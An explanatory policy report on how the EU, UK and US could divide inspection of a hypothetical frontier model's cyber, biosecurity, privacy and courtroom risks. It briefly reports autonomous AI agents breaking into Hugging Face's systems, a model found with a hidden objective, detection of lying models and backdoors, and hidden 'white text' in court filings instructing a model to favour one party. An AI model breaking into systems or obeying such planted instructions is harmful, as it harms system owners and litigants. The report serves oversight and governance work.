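# Which Authority Should Inspect a Frontier AI Model Whose Risks Span Many Domains

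## What it means to inspect a frontier model, and who might do it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both from 2026, were frontier models when they appeared. To inspect a model, a public body examines it through documents, tests or internal access, before or after release. The United States, Britain and the European Union all inspect frontier models in some form, and all have trouble deciding who should do it. A single model can help an attacker break into a network, explain dangerous laboratory work, reveal private information and draft a judge's ruling. Separate agencies, each with its own laws and staff, usually deal with hacking, pathogens, privacy and courts.

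Article 3(63) of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many other products. The definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. This exclusion matters for early inspection, although providers must notify the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

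### One set of weights, several kinds of risk

Most of what a model can do lies in its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training. A model uses the same weights for chemistry, code and any other subject, so a general improvement tends to raise its ability in many fields together, including ones the developer did not target. For example, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 5 outperformed the earlier Opus 4.8 at cyber tasks, even though the company had not specifically trained it for them. Anthropic attributed Opus 5's skill to general gains in capability.

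A company adds safeguards to a model by training it to refuse some requests and by adding classifiers, smaller programs that screen inputs and outputs. Two products can therefore share the same weights and behave very differently. Anthropic told CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, that its Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Mythos, except that questions on topics such as cybersecurity and biology went to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on exploit development, while Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8. An inspector who tested only Fable 5 would have learned a good deal about the safeguards but very little about what the weights could do if someone got past them.

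Suppose a hypothetical Model M is due for release in 30 days. Its developer's tests show that it can find unknown software flaws and answer advanced laboratory questions. It occasionally repeats personal data from its training set, such as a private person's address. A court system has arranged for its staff to use the model to draft rulings. All of this is plausible. For example, GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

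The four problems have different causes. The model's ability to find software flaws and answer laboratory questions comes from its general ability. The leaked addresses come from particular records in the training data, and removing those records would not affect the software exploits. The courtroom risk depends largely on how much the staff rely on a draft and whether a judge checks it.

### What an inspector can ask for

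Inspectors usually start with documents. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists the useful ones: what went into the training data, how the company will deploy the model, what its internal tests found and which safeguards it has added. With these an inspector can see what the company looked for and what it skipped. The instructions a company gives the model before any user arrives can also explain an odd result, since a model may fail to answer a dangerous question because those instructions forbid it, not because it lacks the knowledge. But documents leave the inspector relying on the company's word. OpenAI once assured the evaluation group METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which is useful to know but much less useful than the results themselves.

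Query access, or black-box access, lets the inspector send the model questions and read the answers. For Model M, that would mean giving it programs with known flaws, laboratory problems and mock case files, and trying to extract personal data. A positive result is strong evidence because the inspector has seen the model produce the behaviour. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that researchers have extracted training data from models using query access alone. A negative result is much weaker evidence because no tester can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get past the safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour).

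Inspectors can test a version without safeguards to answer the narrower question of what the model can do. If the finished Model M refuses to discuss a pathogen, the inspector cannot tell whether it lacks the information or was trained to withhold it. A "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, removes much of that doubt and gives a better idea of the worst case. But sharing this version is dangerous. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use it to help with a cyberattack, so the inspector's own security also matters.

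Deeper access lets inspectors look inside the model. With grey-box access, they see some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word, and can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on chosen examples. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting misses. White-box access extends to the weights and everything the model computes to produce an answer. Charnock and colleagues expect white-box access to give the most accurate results but also carry the greatest risk of theft. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting inspectors work on them there.

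Goyal and colleagues measured how much deeper access helps an auditor on three tasks. For each task, they trained a small neural network to act as the auditor and varied how far into the model it could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. When the auditor had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access. Depth of access was decisive when the auditor had to detect whether a developer had swapped the model's real answer for its answer to some other input. For catching lies by large language models, initial access to the hidden layers mattered, but deeper access was not crucial. The first two tests used small classifiers built for the purpose, and none of the three measured a dangerous ability, so the figures do not carry over to Model M's exploits or laboratory answers. The results do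 suggest that an inspector should ask for access that suits the question and give a reason for demanding the weights.

Access to training records is separate from access to the model's internals, and fairly neglected. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) groups training data with source code, documentation and logs as "outside-the-box" access, since an inspector can have all of it without seeing inside the model, or the reverse. Training records are the best evidence about Model M's leaked addresses, because queries can prove that a leak happens but only the training set can show how many such records the developer collected. Goyal and colleagues also cite an exercise in which a team with the weights and the training data uncovered a hidden objective in a model, while a team with only query access did not. Since the successful team had both the weights and the data, the exercise cannot show which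 of them mattered.

In practice, outsiders get much less than this. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that third-party access is often limited to black-box queries and depends on the developer's discretion. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed beforehand, and they could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal and colleagues.

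EU law goes much further on paper. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), national authorities there can demand full access to documentation and datasets for AI systems, obtain source code under certain conditions and carry out unannounced inspections, and the European Commission holds similar powers over the underlying models. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, an access decision may cover source code, weights, the hosting infrastructure and any level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the test.

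Time constrains all of these. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that the British government's testing institute, UK AISI, and the private evaluator Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Model M's 30 days include about 21 working days. A full evaluation would take nearly all of them, so the inspectors could finish only if they had access on the first morning.

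### Power to demand, skill to test, power to stop

It helps to ask whether a candidate inspector can legally demand access to a model, has staff who can test it, and can stop or restrict its release. Access is of little use if the body cannot test the model or if nobody can act on the results. A body's mandate, meaning its legal power and duty to act on a given kind of risk, may let it demand access or restrict a release even if it lacks the staff to use those powers.

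The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, has the clearest power to demand access. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Office evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. It also lets the Commission request access, backed by the threat of a fine. These powers began to apply on 2 August 2026. However, the first hands-on cyber tests to attract notice were at ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra in September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Article 92 gives ENISA no power of its own to demand a model. ENISA had access to Astra within about a week of its release, but received Mythos 5 more than three months after Anthropic agreed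 in principle to provide it. The Commission did not say whether outside pressure had been decisive.

UK AISI is the clearest example of an inspector with technical skill but no legal power. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published under the institute's earlier name, states that it is not a regulator and takes no responsibility for release decisions. The institute tests models before and after release in voluntary collaboration with developers. It had tested more than 30 by October 2025, according to a parliamentary answer by the minister Kanishka Narayan, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Narayan has since defended the voluntary system without ruling out a law, eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports. Currently, the institute could not compel Model M's developer to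 take part. If it tested Model M and found problems, it could warn ministers and the company.

The best example of the power to stop a release is American. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company, unable to sort its users by nationality at that scale, disabled both models for everyone. The order was an export control, which is the responsibility of the Bureau of Industry and Security in the Commerce Department. When a member of Congress asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, replied that another part of the department handled assessment, S&P Global (2026) reported. Kessler meant CAISI, the department's testing centre, formerly the US AI Safety Institute and called CAISSI since autumn 2026. It is unclear from his testimony how far CAISI's findings shaped the order,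 but different offices were responsible for testing the models and restricting them. US officials and UK AISI had both helped to probe Fable 5's safeguards before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls about two and a half weeks after the order, once Anthropic had accepted certain conditions, DW reported.

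CAISI works through voluntary agreements and focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported in May that these agreements let CAISI study models with reduced or no safeguards in classified settings. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US military's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, has some of the government's deepest technical talent in that field, according to Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*. A data protection authority is an independent regulator that enforces privacy law, so its mandate covers Model M's leaked addresses but not the model's software exploits as such.

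Of these bodies, the EU AI Office comes closest to having everything an inspector needs. It can demand access, it has its own technical staff, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also act in an emergency before opening formal proceedings, but the European Commission's regulation requires a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the AI Act. Evidence that Model M is dangerous would therefore not be enough by itself for emergency action.

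### Three ways to assign the work

A government can hand the inspection to a lead agency, an existing body that runs it and makes the decision after consulting others. For Model M, this might be the national cybersecurity agency, which would get access to the model, consult biologists, the data protection authority and the courts, and then decide. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the NSA's director a similar role, but only for deciding which models have cyber abilities strong enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

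A joint panel is a standing group of agencies that test or decide together, each under its own legal mandate. For Model M, the cybersecurity agency would run the exploit tests, a government laboratory would run the biology tests, and the data protection authority would look for personal data. The agencies might share one access arrangement and one timetable. The American TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI leads, brings agencies together in this way to test models for national security risks.

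The remaining design is a specialised AI office, which a government creates to examine AI models across all domains of risk. One team would run every test on Model M, borrow experts where it lacked knowledge, and pass its findings to whoever needed them. Such offices can have different powers to act on a bad result. Of UK AISI and the EU AI Office, for example, only the EU AI Office can order a model off the market.

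## Matching each risk to the authorities that have power over it

Before a government chooses between a lead agency, a joint panel and a specialised AI office, it should find out which bodies already have power over each of Model M's risks. For each risk, it must work out what evidence would settle the matter, who may legally demand that evidence, who can produce it and who may act on it. The courtroom risk falls largely to the courts that use the model, while cyber, biosecurity and privacy risks fall to other bodies. The answers differ greatly between the United States, the EU and Britain.

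### Cyber

To judge Model M's hacking ability, an inspector needs to find out what it can break into, how much human help it needs and how much its safeguards limit it. The inspector should also list the software flaws the model finds during testing, since the software's owners will have to fix them.

Executive Order 14409 divides this work among several US agencies. The NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks, develop the classified benchmark that the NSA's director uses to decide which models are covered. According to the Federal Register text, developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to "other trusted partners". That period can end well before the public release. If Model M's developer planned to let a few banks use it in ten days, the government would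 have only ten days with it.

All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using its section on frontier models to create a mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the danger. The White House finalised the framework in August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), but did not publish the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the unknowns. An outsider could not have checked whether it covered Model M.

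Even if the NSA's director decided that Model M was a covered frontier model, that decision would not stop its release. The law-firm site WSGR Data Advisor argues that such a model would be a strong candidate for export controls, since the order's ban on mandatory licensing does not mention them. The Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. They are poorly suited to preventing an attack, however, because they restrict foreign access and an attacker may well be American.

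CISA can act on the systems a model might attack instead of on the model. Suppose the NSA finds that Model M can break into a widely used file server. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to patch their servers, and a clearinghouse led by the Treasury can help get the patch to everyone else. This may be the most useful response, since attackers could find the same flaw with another model. But Horizon reported in June that CISA had lost about a third of its staff over the previous year and was on its third acting director.

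In the EU, the Commission can demand access to Model M, and ENISA can help test it. Britain has two bodies with relevant skills, UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ. The Centre advises organisations on cyber defence and helps them handle serious attacks. Neither body is a regulator, so both would need the developer's consent to test Model M.

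### Biosecurity

The evidence needed to settle the biological risk is harder to specify. Plenty of dangerous-sounding information is already in textbooks, so the inspector needs to find out how much Model M helps a person with some training beyond what a library and a search engine would. This requires specialists who can write realistic laboratory problems and recognise correct answers. Some of those answers would themselves be dangerous, so the specialists also need a secure place to work.

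The United States has such people, mostly outside the agencies that the executive order put in charge. Horizon notes that the Energy Department's three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, have classified facilities and deep expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, knows the civilian side of the science. When the TRAINS Taskforce began in November 2024, its members included NIH and the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The NSA is no substitute for them, because biological and chemical weapons are "not exactly the expertise" that it holds, as Uren (2026) put it in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*.

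None of these experts can demand access to Model M or delay its release. American biosecurity law mostly controls materials. For example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture regulate laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Model M's developer holds no pathogens, so this law gives the CDC no power over it. The executive order does not give these experts that power either, because it would not cover a model that was brilliant at virology but poor at hacking. It also gives the Energy Department no task.

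*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies jointly set hazard levels for AI, each with its own required safeguards. It bases this idea on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the CDC's biosafety levels. With a shared scale, the biologists would at least know what they were testing for. However, a pathogen's properties are fairly stable, while a developer can change a model's hazard in an afternoon by fine-tuning it or removing a classifier. An AI hazard level would therefore have to apply to a particular version with particular safeguards, and the agencies would have to revisit it often.

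A biological scare may change these arrangements, much as Mythos changed American policy on cyber. Horizon reports that Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, expects such a scare soon, though many people are sceptical. If one happened, the offices that deal with disease outbreaks would probably want a larger role, but they would be starting late.

The EU's legal position is stronger. Its Code of Practice treats chemical and biological risks as systemic, so the AI Office's powers over Model M extend to them, but the Office would still have to find biologists to assess those risks. In Britain, UK AISI could test Model M with help from government scientists, such as those at the Porton Down defence laboratory, but again only if the developer agreed.

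### Privacy

Regulators are in a stronger position on privacy, at least in Europe. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies whenever an organisation processes personal data. It was unclear for some time whether a trained model counts as personal data, because its weights are only numbers and contain no file of addresses that someone could open.

In September 2024 the Irish regulator put this question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), issued that December, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, because information about people may remain "absorbed" in its parameters, so authorities have to decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting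 personal data directly from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, deliberately or by accident, are both insignificant for every person in the training data. The authority must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given their cost, the time they take and the technology available.

Model M would almost certainly fail this test, since it sometimes produces a private person's address. The developer could add a filter that blocks addresses in the output, which would help with queries but wouldn't stop someone who had the weights from extracting addresses directly. The EDPB also accepts that a model open to the public may need tougher tests than one that only a company's employees can use.

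If Model M is found to contain personal data, the GDPR applies to it, and the developer must show a legal basis for using the data. The finding alone does not mean that the developer broke the law. Companies often rely on "legitimate interest", which requires that the interest be lawful and clearly stated, that the data be necessary to pursue it, and that the interests of the people concerned not outweigh it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which went out for consultation in July, give an inspector concrete measures to look for, such as setting precise criteria for what to collect, excluding websites that structurally contain certain kinds of data, and filtering the text again after collection.

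The evidence that a model is anonymous is therefore mostly documents, backed by tests. Under Opinion 28/2024, an authority should look for the sources of each training dataset, the measures taken to make people harder to identify, and reports of who tested the model, when and how. The tests should include trying to make the model repeat its training data and trying to work out whether a given person's record was in it. Resistance to known attacks is evidence only about those attacks. If the authority still cannot confirm that the model is anonymous, it may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. The burden is therefore on the developer, whereas an American agency that wants to test a model for cyber risk has to persuade the developer to give it access.

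If the authority finds a violation, it can also fine the developer, temporarily limit the processing or order the erasure of the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If erasing only that part is impossible, the EDPB says the authority may order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model or both, provided this is proportionate, though retraining the model may be enough to avoid this. An order to destroy Model M would be hard to justify over a handful of leaked addresses, and the authority would more likely require better filtering and a cleaned dataset. When the model is on sale across the EU, deciding which country's authority takes the case is a further complication.

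The AI Office may be examining the same model at the same time. Fazlioglu's *EU AI Act* (2026) describes the AI Act as a product safety law and the GDPR as a law that directly protects fundamental rights, and finds overlap and some tension between them. Leaking a single address can break the GDPR without being a systemic risk under the AI Act. A developer can also comply with one law and break the other, since Opinion 28/2024 does not change the powers of the AI Act's authorities. According to the EDPB's *109th Plenary meeting*, the EDPB has been drafting joint guidelines with the AI Office. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that the final version could come by the end of 2026.

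Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), enforces a law derived from the GDPR. Jameson's *Mind the gap* finds that its expectations of developers broadly match the EU's but differ in practical detail and documentation. So far the ICO has preferred persuasion. Poireault's *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (2026) reports that in October ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, had made or promised changes after the ICO pressed them to be more open about personal data. The ICO has also taken firmer action, opening formal investigations into two companies over the Grok AI system. Its *We’re influencing change to AI products and services* (2026) reports that its work stopped some data processing until companies could meet their legal obligations.

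American privacy law is much narrower, with no general federal statute like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and in past settlements it has made companies delete algorithms built on improperly obtained data. State laws add rights that vary by state. For Model M, the FTC would probably start with what the developer had promised people about their data. If the addresses came from public web pages and the company had promised nothing, the FTC's case would be weak, even though a European authority could pursue the same leak.

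### The table for Model M

The table sets out the position for Model M before release. For the United States it covers federal bodies only.

| Risk and place | Evidence needed | Who may demand it | Who can produce it | Who may act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, US | Score on the classified benchmark; list of flaws found | Nobody under the executive order, since access is voluntary | NSA, CAISI | Commerce, through export controls; CISA, by ordering civilian agencies to patch |
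| Cyber, EU | Exploit tests; the developer's risk assessment | European Commission | AI Office, ENISA | European Commission, under the AI Act |
| Cyber, UK | Exploit tests; list of flaws found | No dedicated power | UK AISI, National Cyber Security Centre | No dedicated power over the model; the Centre can warn likely targets |
| Biosecurity, US | Laboratory problems put to a version without safeguards | No dedicated power | Energy Department laboratories, NIH, CAISI | Commerce, if an export control fits |
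| Biosecurity, EU | The same tests; the developer's risk assessment | European Commission | AI Office with outside biologists | European Commission, under the AI Act |
| Biosecurity, UK | The same tests | No dedicated power | UK AISI with government scientists | No dedicated power |
| Privacy, US | The company's promises; how it obtained the data | FTC, within consumer protection law | The developer, from its records; outside testers | FTC |
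| Privacy, EU | Training sources; extraction tests; legal basis | National data protection authority | The developer, with checks by the authority | The same authority, up to erasure of the model |
| Privacy, UK | Legal basis; openness; people's rights; safeguards | ICO | The developer, with checks by the ICO | ICO |

A table like this for a real model should cite the legal provision that gives each listed authority its power. Otherwise it is easy to put the NSA in the third column because it is powerful and knows a lot about hacking, even though the order gives it no right to demand anything.

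### Gaps and overlaps

A gap exists where no public body has the power or the skill to take one of these steps. Most gaps in the table are in the "who may demand it" column. The United States, for example, has excellent biologists, but no one there has a dedicated power to require that they be allowed to examine Model M. An overlap exists where two or more bodies can take the same step on the same risk, as when a data protection authority and the AI Office both ask how the developer handled its training data.

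Another problem with the American cyber row is that the system works only if the NSA passes its results to Commerce in a form Commerce can use. The NSA can produce the evidence and Commerce can act on it, so an organisation chart would show full coverage even if that transfer failed.

Some risks also belong to more than one category. Training data scraped from the web may contain passwords and API keys, the codes that let one program use another. Poireault reported that the ICO pointed out that attackers could use leaked passwords and keys to get into other systems. If Model M repeated a hospital's password, the leak would be both a privacy and a security matter. A privacy regulator might record it as just another leak and never tell the people who could change the password.

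There is a good case for removing overlap. Each extra inspection takes some of the developer's staff time and some of Model M's 30 days, and each extra copy of a version without safeguards is another copy that could be stolen. Two agencies may also give contradictory orders. For instance, if a data protection authority made the developer retrain Model M, the cyber and biology results would describe weights that the company no longer planned to release. Sharing responsibility also makes it easier for agencies to do nothing, because each can assume that the other is inspecting. The executive order tries to reduce one kind of duplication by asking the Treasury's clearinghouse to "deconflict" the government's and companies' scanning for software flaws.

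*Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), by the political scientist Martin Landau, makes the classic case for keeping some overlap. Landau borrowed the idea from engineering. A car with two separate braking circuits can still stop if one fails, so the second circuit isn't wasteful. He argued that duplication could make public administration more reliable in the same way, and that reformers who cut all of it might be removing a backup.

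In *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2006), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued that a legislature might deliberately give two agencies power over the same matter, because this can make them compete and so give each a reason to build expertise. Gersen uses "underlap" for what this report calls a gap. His argument is weaker for Model M's biological risk, because two agencies competing for the same few specialists might both end up with too few.

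Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi's *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012) focused more on how agencies manage overlap. It argued that coordination is often better than merging agencies or redrawing their powers, and it discussed tools such as duties to consult, written agreements and joint rules. This seems the most useful of the three for filling in the table, since it separates the problems of having two agencies from the problems that arise when they don't coordinate. A shared timetable would remove much of the burden on Model M's developer and leave both agencies' powers in place. But coordination would not fill a gap where no agency has the necessary power.

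### How much a second tester adds

To illustrate Landau's argument with numbers, suppose Model M has a dangerous ability, and a tester of the usual quality misses such an ability 20% of the time. If a second tester is just as good and works independently, the chance that both miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%. The second tester cuts the risk of a miss by four-fifths, which few other changes to an inspection would do. A third would lower the risk to 0.8%.

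The 4% failure rate assumes that someone acts when either tester raises the alarm. If both had to agree first, the inspection would succeed only when both found the danger, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. It would then fail 36% of the time, compared with 20% for a single tester. However, acting on a single alarm leads to more false alarms. If each tester wrongly condemns 10% of safe models, at least one of the two will do so 19% of the time. A government that wants the benefit of a second tester therefore needs a quick way to check an alarm that only one of them raises.

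The calculation also depends heavily on the testers' misses being independent. If both testers draw their questions from the same collection, there might be a 10% chance that it has nothing on Model M's particular ability, in which case both miss the danger. If each tester also independently misses the danger one time in nine when the collection does cover it, each one's overall miss rate is still 20%, but the chance that both miss is 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)², or about 11%. That is nearly three times the original figure. Adding more testers who use the same collection hardly helps, because the chance that they all miss can't fall below 10%.

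Shared questions are only one way this can happen. Two teams may use the same method to get answers out of a model and give up at the same point. Both may receive the version with safeguards and be blocked by the same classifier. Both may also rely on the developer's account of the training data. In privacy testing, two authorities that run the same well-known extraction attacks will both be reassured by a clean result, and a new attack will surprise them both.

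Real testers share a lot of their work. According to Horizon, the NSA's AI Security Center works with CAISI on evaluations. NIST announced that the members of the TRAINS Taskforce would develop methods and benchmarks together and run joint exercises. Sharing makes sense because good biological tests are expensive and most agencies could not write their own. But a government should not count these bodies as independent testers and expect the 4%.

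For Model M, a sensible compromise would be for the two cyber teams to share access arrangements but run separate tests. Both could work on the developer's servers under one set of security rules. One could test the model on programs with known flaws while the other tested it in attacks on a mock company network, and neither would see the other's results until both had reported. They would need to work at the same time because the schedule has no room for two full evaluations in a row.

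## When courts use the model

The courtroom risk differs from Model M's other risks because judges are independent of the government. An agency that tests Model M for cyber risk is examining a company's product, but if it examined how judges use the model, it would be looking into how they decide cases, many of which involve the government as a party. A ministry that had lost a run of asylum appeals might press the inspectors to blame the judges' software. Even if no ministry did this, people who lost cases against the state would have reason to wonder whether the government had influenced the judges.

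The risk depends as much on how judges use the model as on the model itself. Suppose Model M makes a serious legal mistake in 2% of its drafts and judges catch 90% of those mistakes. Then 0.2% of rulings contain a serious mistake. Now suppose the developer halves the model's error rate to 1%, but judges come to trust the model and catch only half of its mistakes. The share of rulings with a serious mistake rises to 0.5%. In this invented example, an inspector who tested only the model could report an improvement even though the courts were issuing more bad rulings.

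### What EU law treats as high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses, which the Act allows but subjects to requirements such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. Point 8(a) covers systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. The European Commission's published examples of high-risk systems include one that reads the submissions, finds the relevant law and drafts the reasoning, and one that drafts small-claims decisions from templates. Its examples of uses that are not high-risk include transcribing hearings, searching case law by keyword and polishing the style of a finished judgment.

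Some of these distinctions are narrow. A tool that searches for cases on family maintenance counts as a search engine, but one that picks precedents by analysing the facts of a particular dispute is high-risk. A transcription tool may become high-risk if it also selects the key arguments. When a system for repetitive cases extracts facts, finds similar decisions and suggests text for the ruling, the Commission assesses all three functions together, so a supplier can't avoid the rules by presenting each one as harmless.

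Drafting rulings with Model M is clearly a high-risk use. However, the classification depends on a system's intended purpose, and Model M is a general-purpose model. The purpose is plain if its developer sells a drafting tool to courts, but if a judge pastes a case file into the ordinary chat window, it is much less clear that anyone has supplied a high-risk system. Article 25 of the Act partly addresses this, because an organisation that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties. A court administration that set up Model M for drafting might therefore become responsible for it as a software company would.

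### Who supervises a court's AI in the EU

Under the current rule, in paragraph 8 of the European Commission's *Article 74*, each member state must choose either its data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions as the supervisors under the EU's data protection directive for law enforcement. Those conditions include independence, so an ordinary ministry department would not qualify. Under the same paragraph, supervision must "in no way affect the independence of judicial authorities" or interfere with their judicial work. Under paragraph 9, the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees AI in the EU's own institutions, except for the Court of Justice when it acts as a court.

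The AI Office has less authority over AI systems used in courts than over the models they run on. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, gave the Office exclusive supervision of many AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, but not of systems for the administration of justice. If Model M's developer also sold the drafting tool, the Commission could inspect the model, but a national authority would supervise the tool.

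Article 55(3) of the GDPR bars data protection authorities from supervising how courts process personal data when the courts act in their judicial capacity. The GDPR still applies to the courts, and its recitals suggest giving this supervision to bodies within the judicial system. A country's data protection authority could therefore supervise the drafting tool under the AI Act but have no power under the GDPR over the case files that judges put into it.

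Together, the two laws seem to let the authority question the supplier but not the judge. It could demand the tool's documentation and training data, but it could not ask why a judge accepted Model M's draft in a custody case. It is less clear whether it could demand the logs of what judges typed and which drafts they accepted. These logs would be the best evidence that judges were relying too much on Model M, but they are also close to a record of the judges' deliberations. Neither provision mentions such logs, and a cautious authority would probably leave them to the courts.

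Very little of this supervision has had any practical effect yet. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. A system already in service by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A court that adopted a Model M drafting tool in early 2027 might therefore use it for more than three years before the requirements applied. Replacing Model M with its successor might count as a significant change and end the exemption early. Developers release new frontier models every few months, so this question will come up often.

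### Guidance and errors in England

England has no equivalent of Annex III, and its government largely leaves the use of AI in the courts to the judges. When a member of the House of Lords asked about safeguards, the justice minister replied that the independent judiciary had "their own procedures and policies" (Levitt, 2025, *Courts*).

The main document is the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which was still the latest version in October 2026. It makes judges personally responsible for everything produced in their name and tells them to always read the underlying documents. It accepts AI for summarising long texts if someone checks the summary. It advises against using AI for legal research that the judge cannot verify, and against using it for legal analysis, on the ground that public chatbots do not reason convincingly.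 That assessment dates from October 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since.

The guidance does not generally require judges to disclose how they prepared a judgment. Someone who lost a case might never learn that Model M had drafted part of the ruling, and so could not raise it on appeal. A reasonable defence is that judges do not usually disclose a clerk's research notes either, and an appeal court can correct bad reasoning whoever wrote it. But an appeal court is much less likely to notice that a draft left out awkward evidence.

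The guidance also warns about "white text", which a computer can read but a person cannot see. A party could use it to hide an instruction in its filing telling Model M to favour its side, and even a judge who read every page would miss it. Security testers know this kind of attack well, so the cyber inspector could help the courts even if it knows no law.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published in October 2026, promises that AI will support judicial decisions without replacing them, subject to "strict safeguards and robust testing". It guides senior judges in their work with the courts service and the Ministry of Justice. The ministry's role is delicate because it also supplies AI tools. In June it announced a trial of AI to analyse case material and do legal research for Crown Court judges, as Scottish Legal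 News' *England* reported. The Crown Court hears serious criminal cases, most of which the state prosecutes. A ministry that chooses the software used to summarise the prosecution's evidence may have more influence over judges than an inspector would.

The best-known AI errors in English courts are in lawyers' filings. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), the High Court found that 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The client had done the research, partly with AI tools, and the solicitor had not checked it. According to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026), the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, recommended at the end of October 2026 that witnesses and experts declare their use of AI in preparing statements and reports, but this is not yet a requirement.

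### Guidance and errors in the United States

Two US federal judges admitted that AI had been used to prepare court documents they issued with mistakes, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. The judiciary then described its July 2025 guidance in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley. The guidance tells judges not to delegate core judicial functions to AI and to check everything it produces. The judiciary had not published the guidance, so before the letter outsiders had no standard for judging the two errors.

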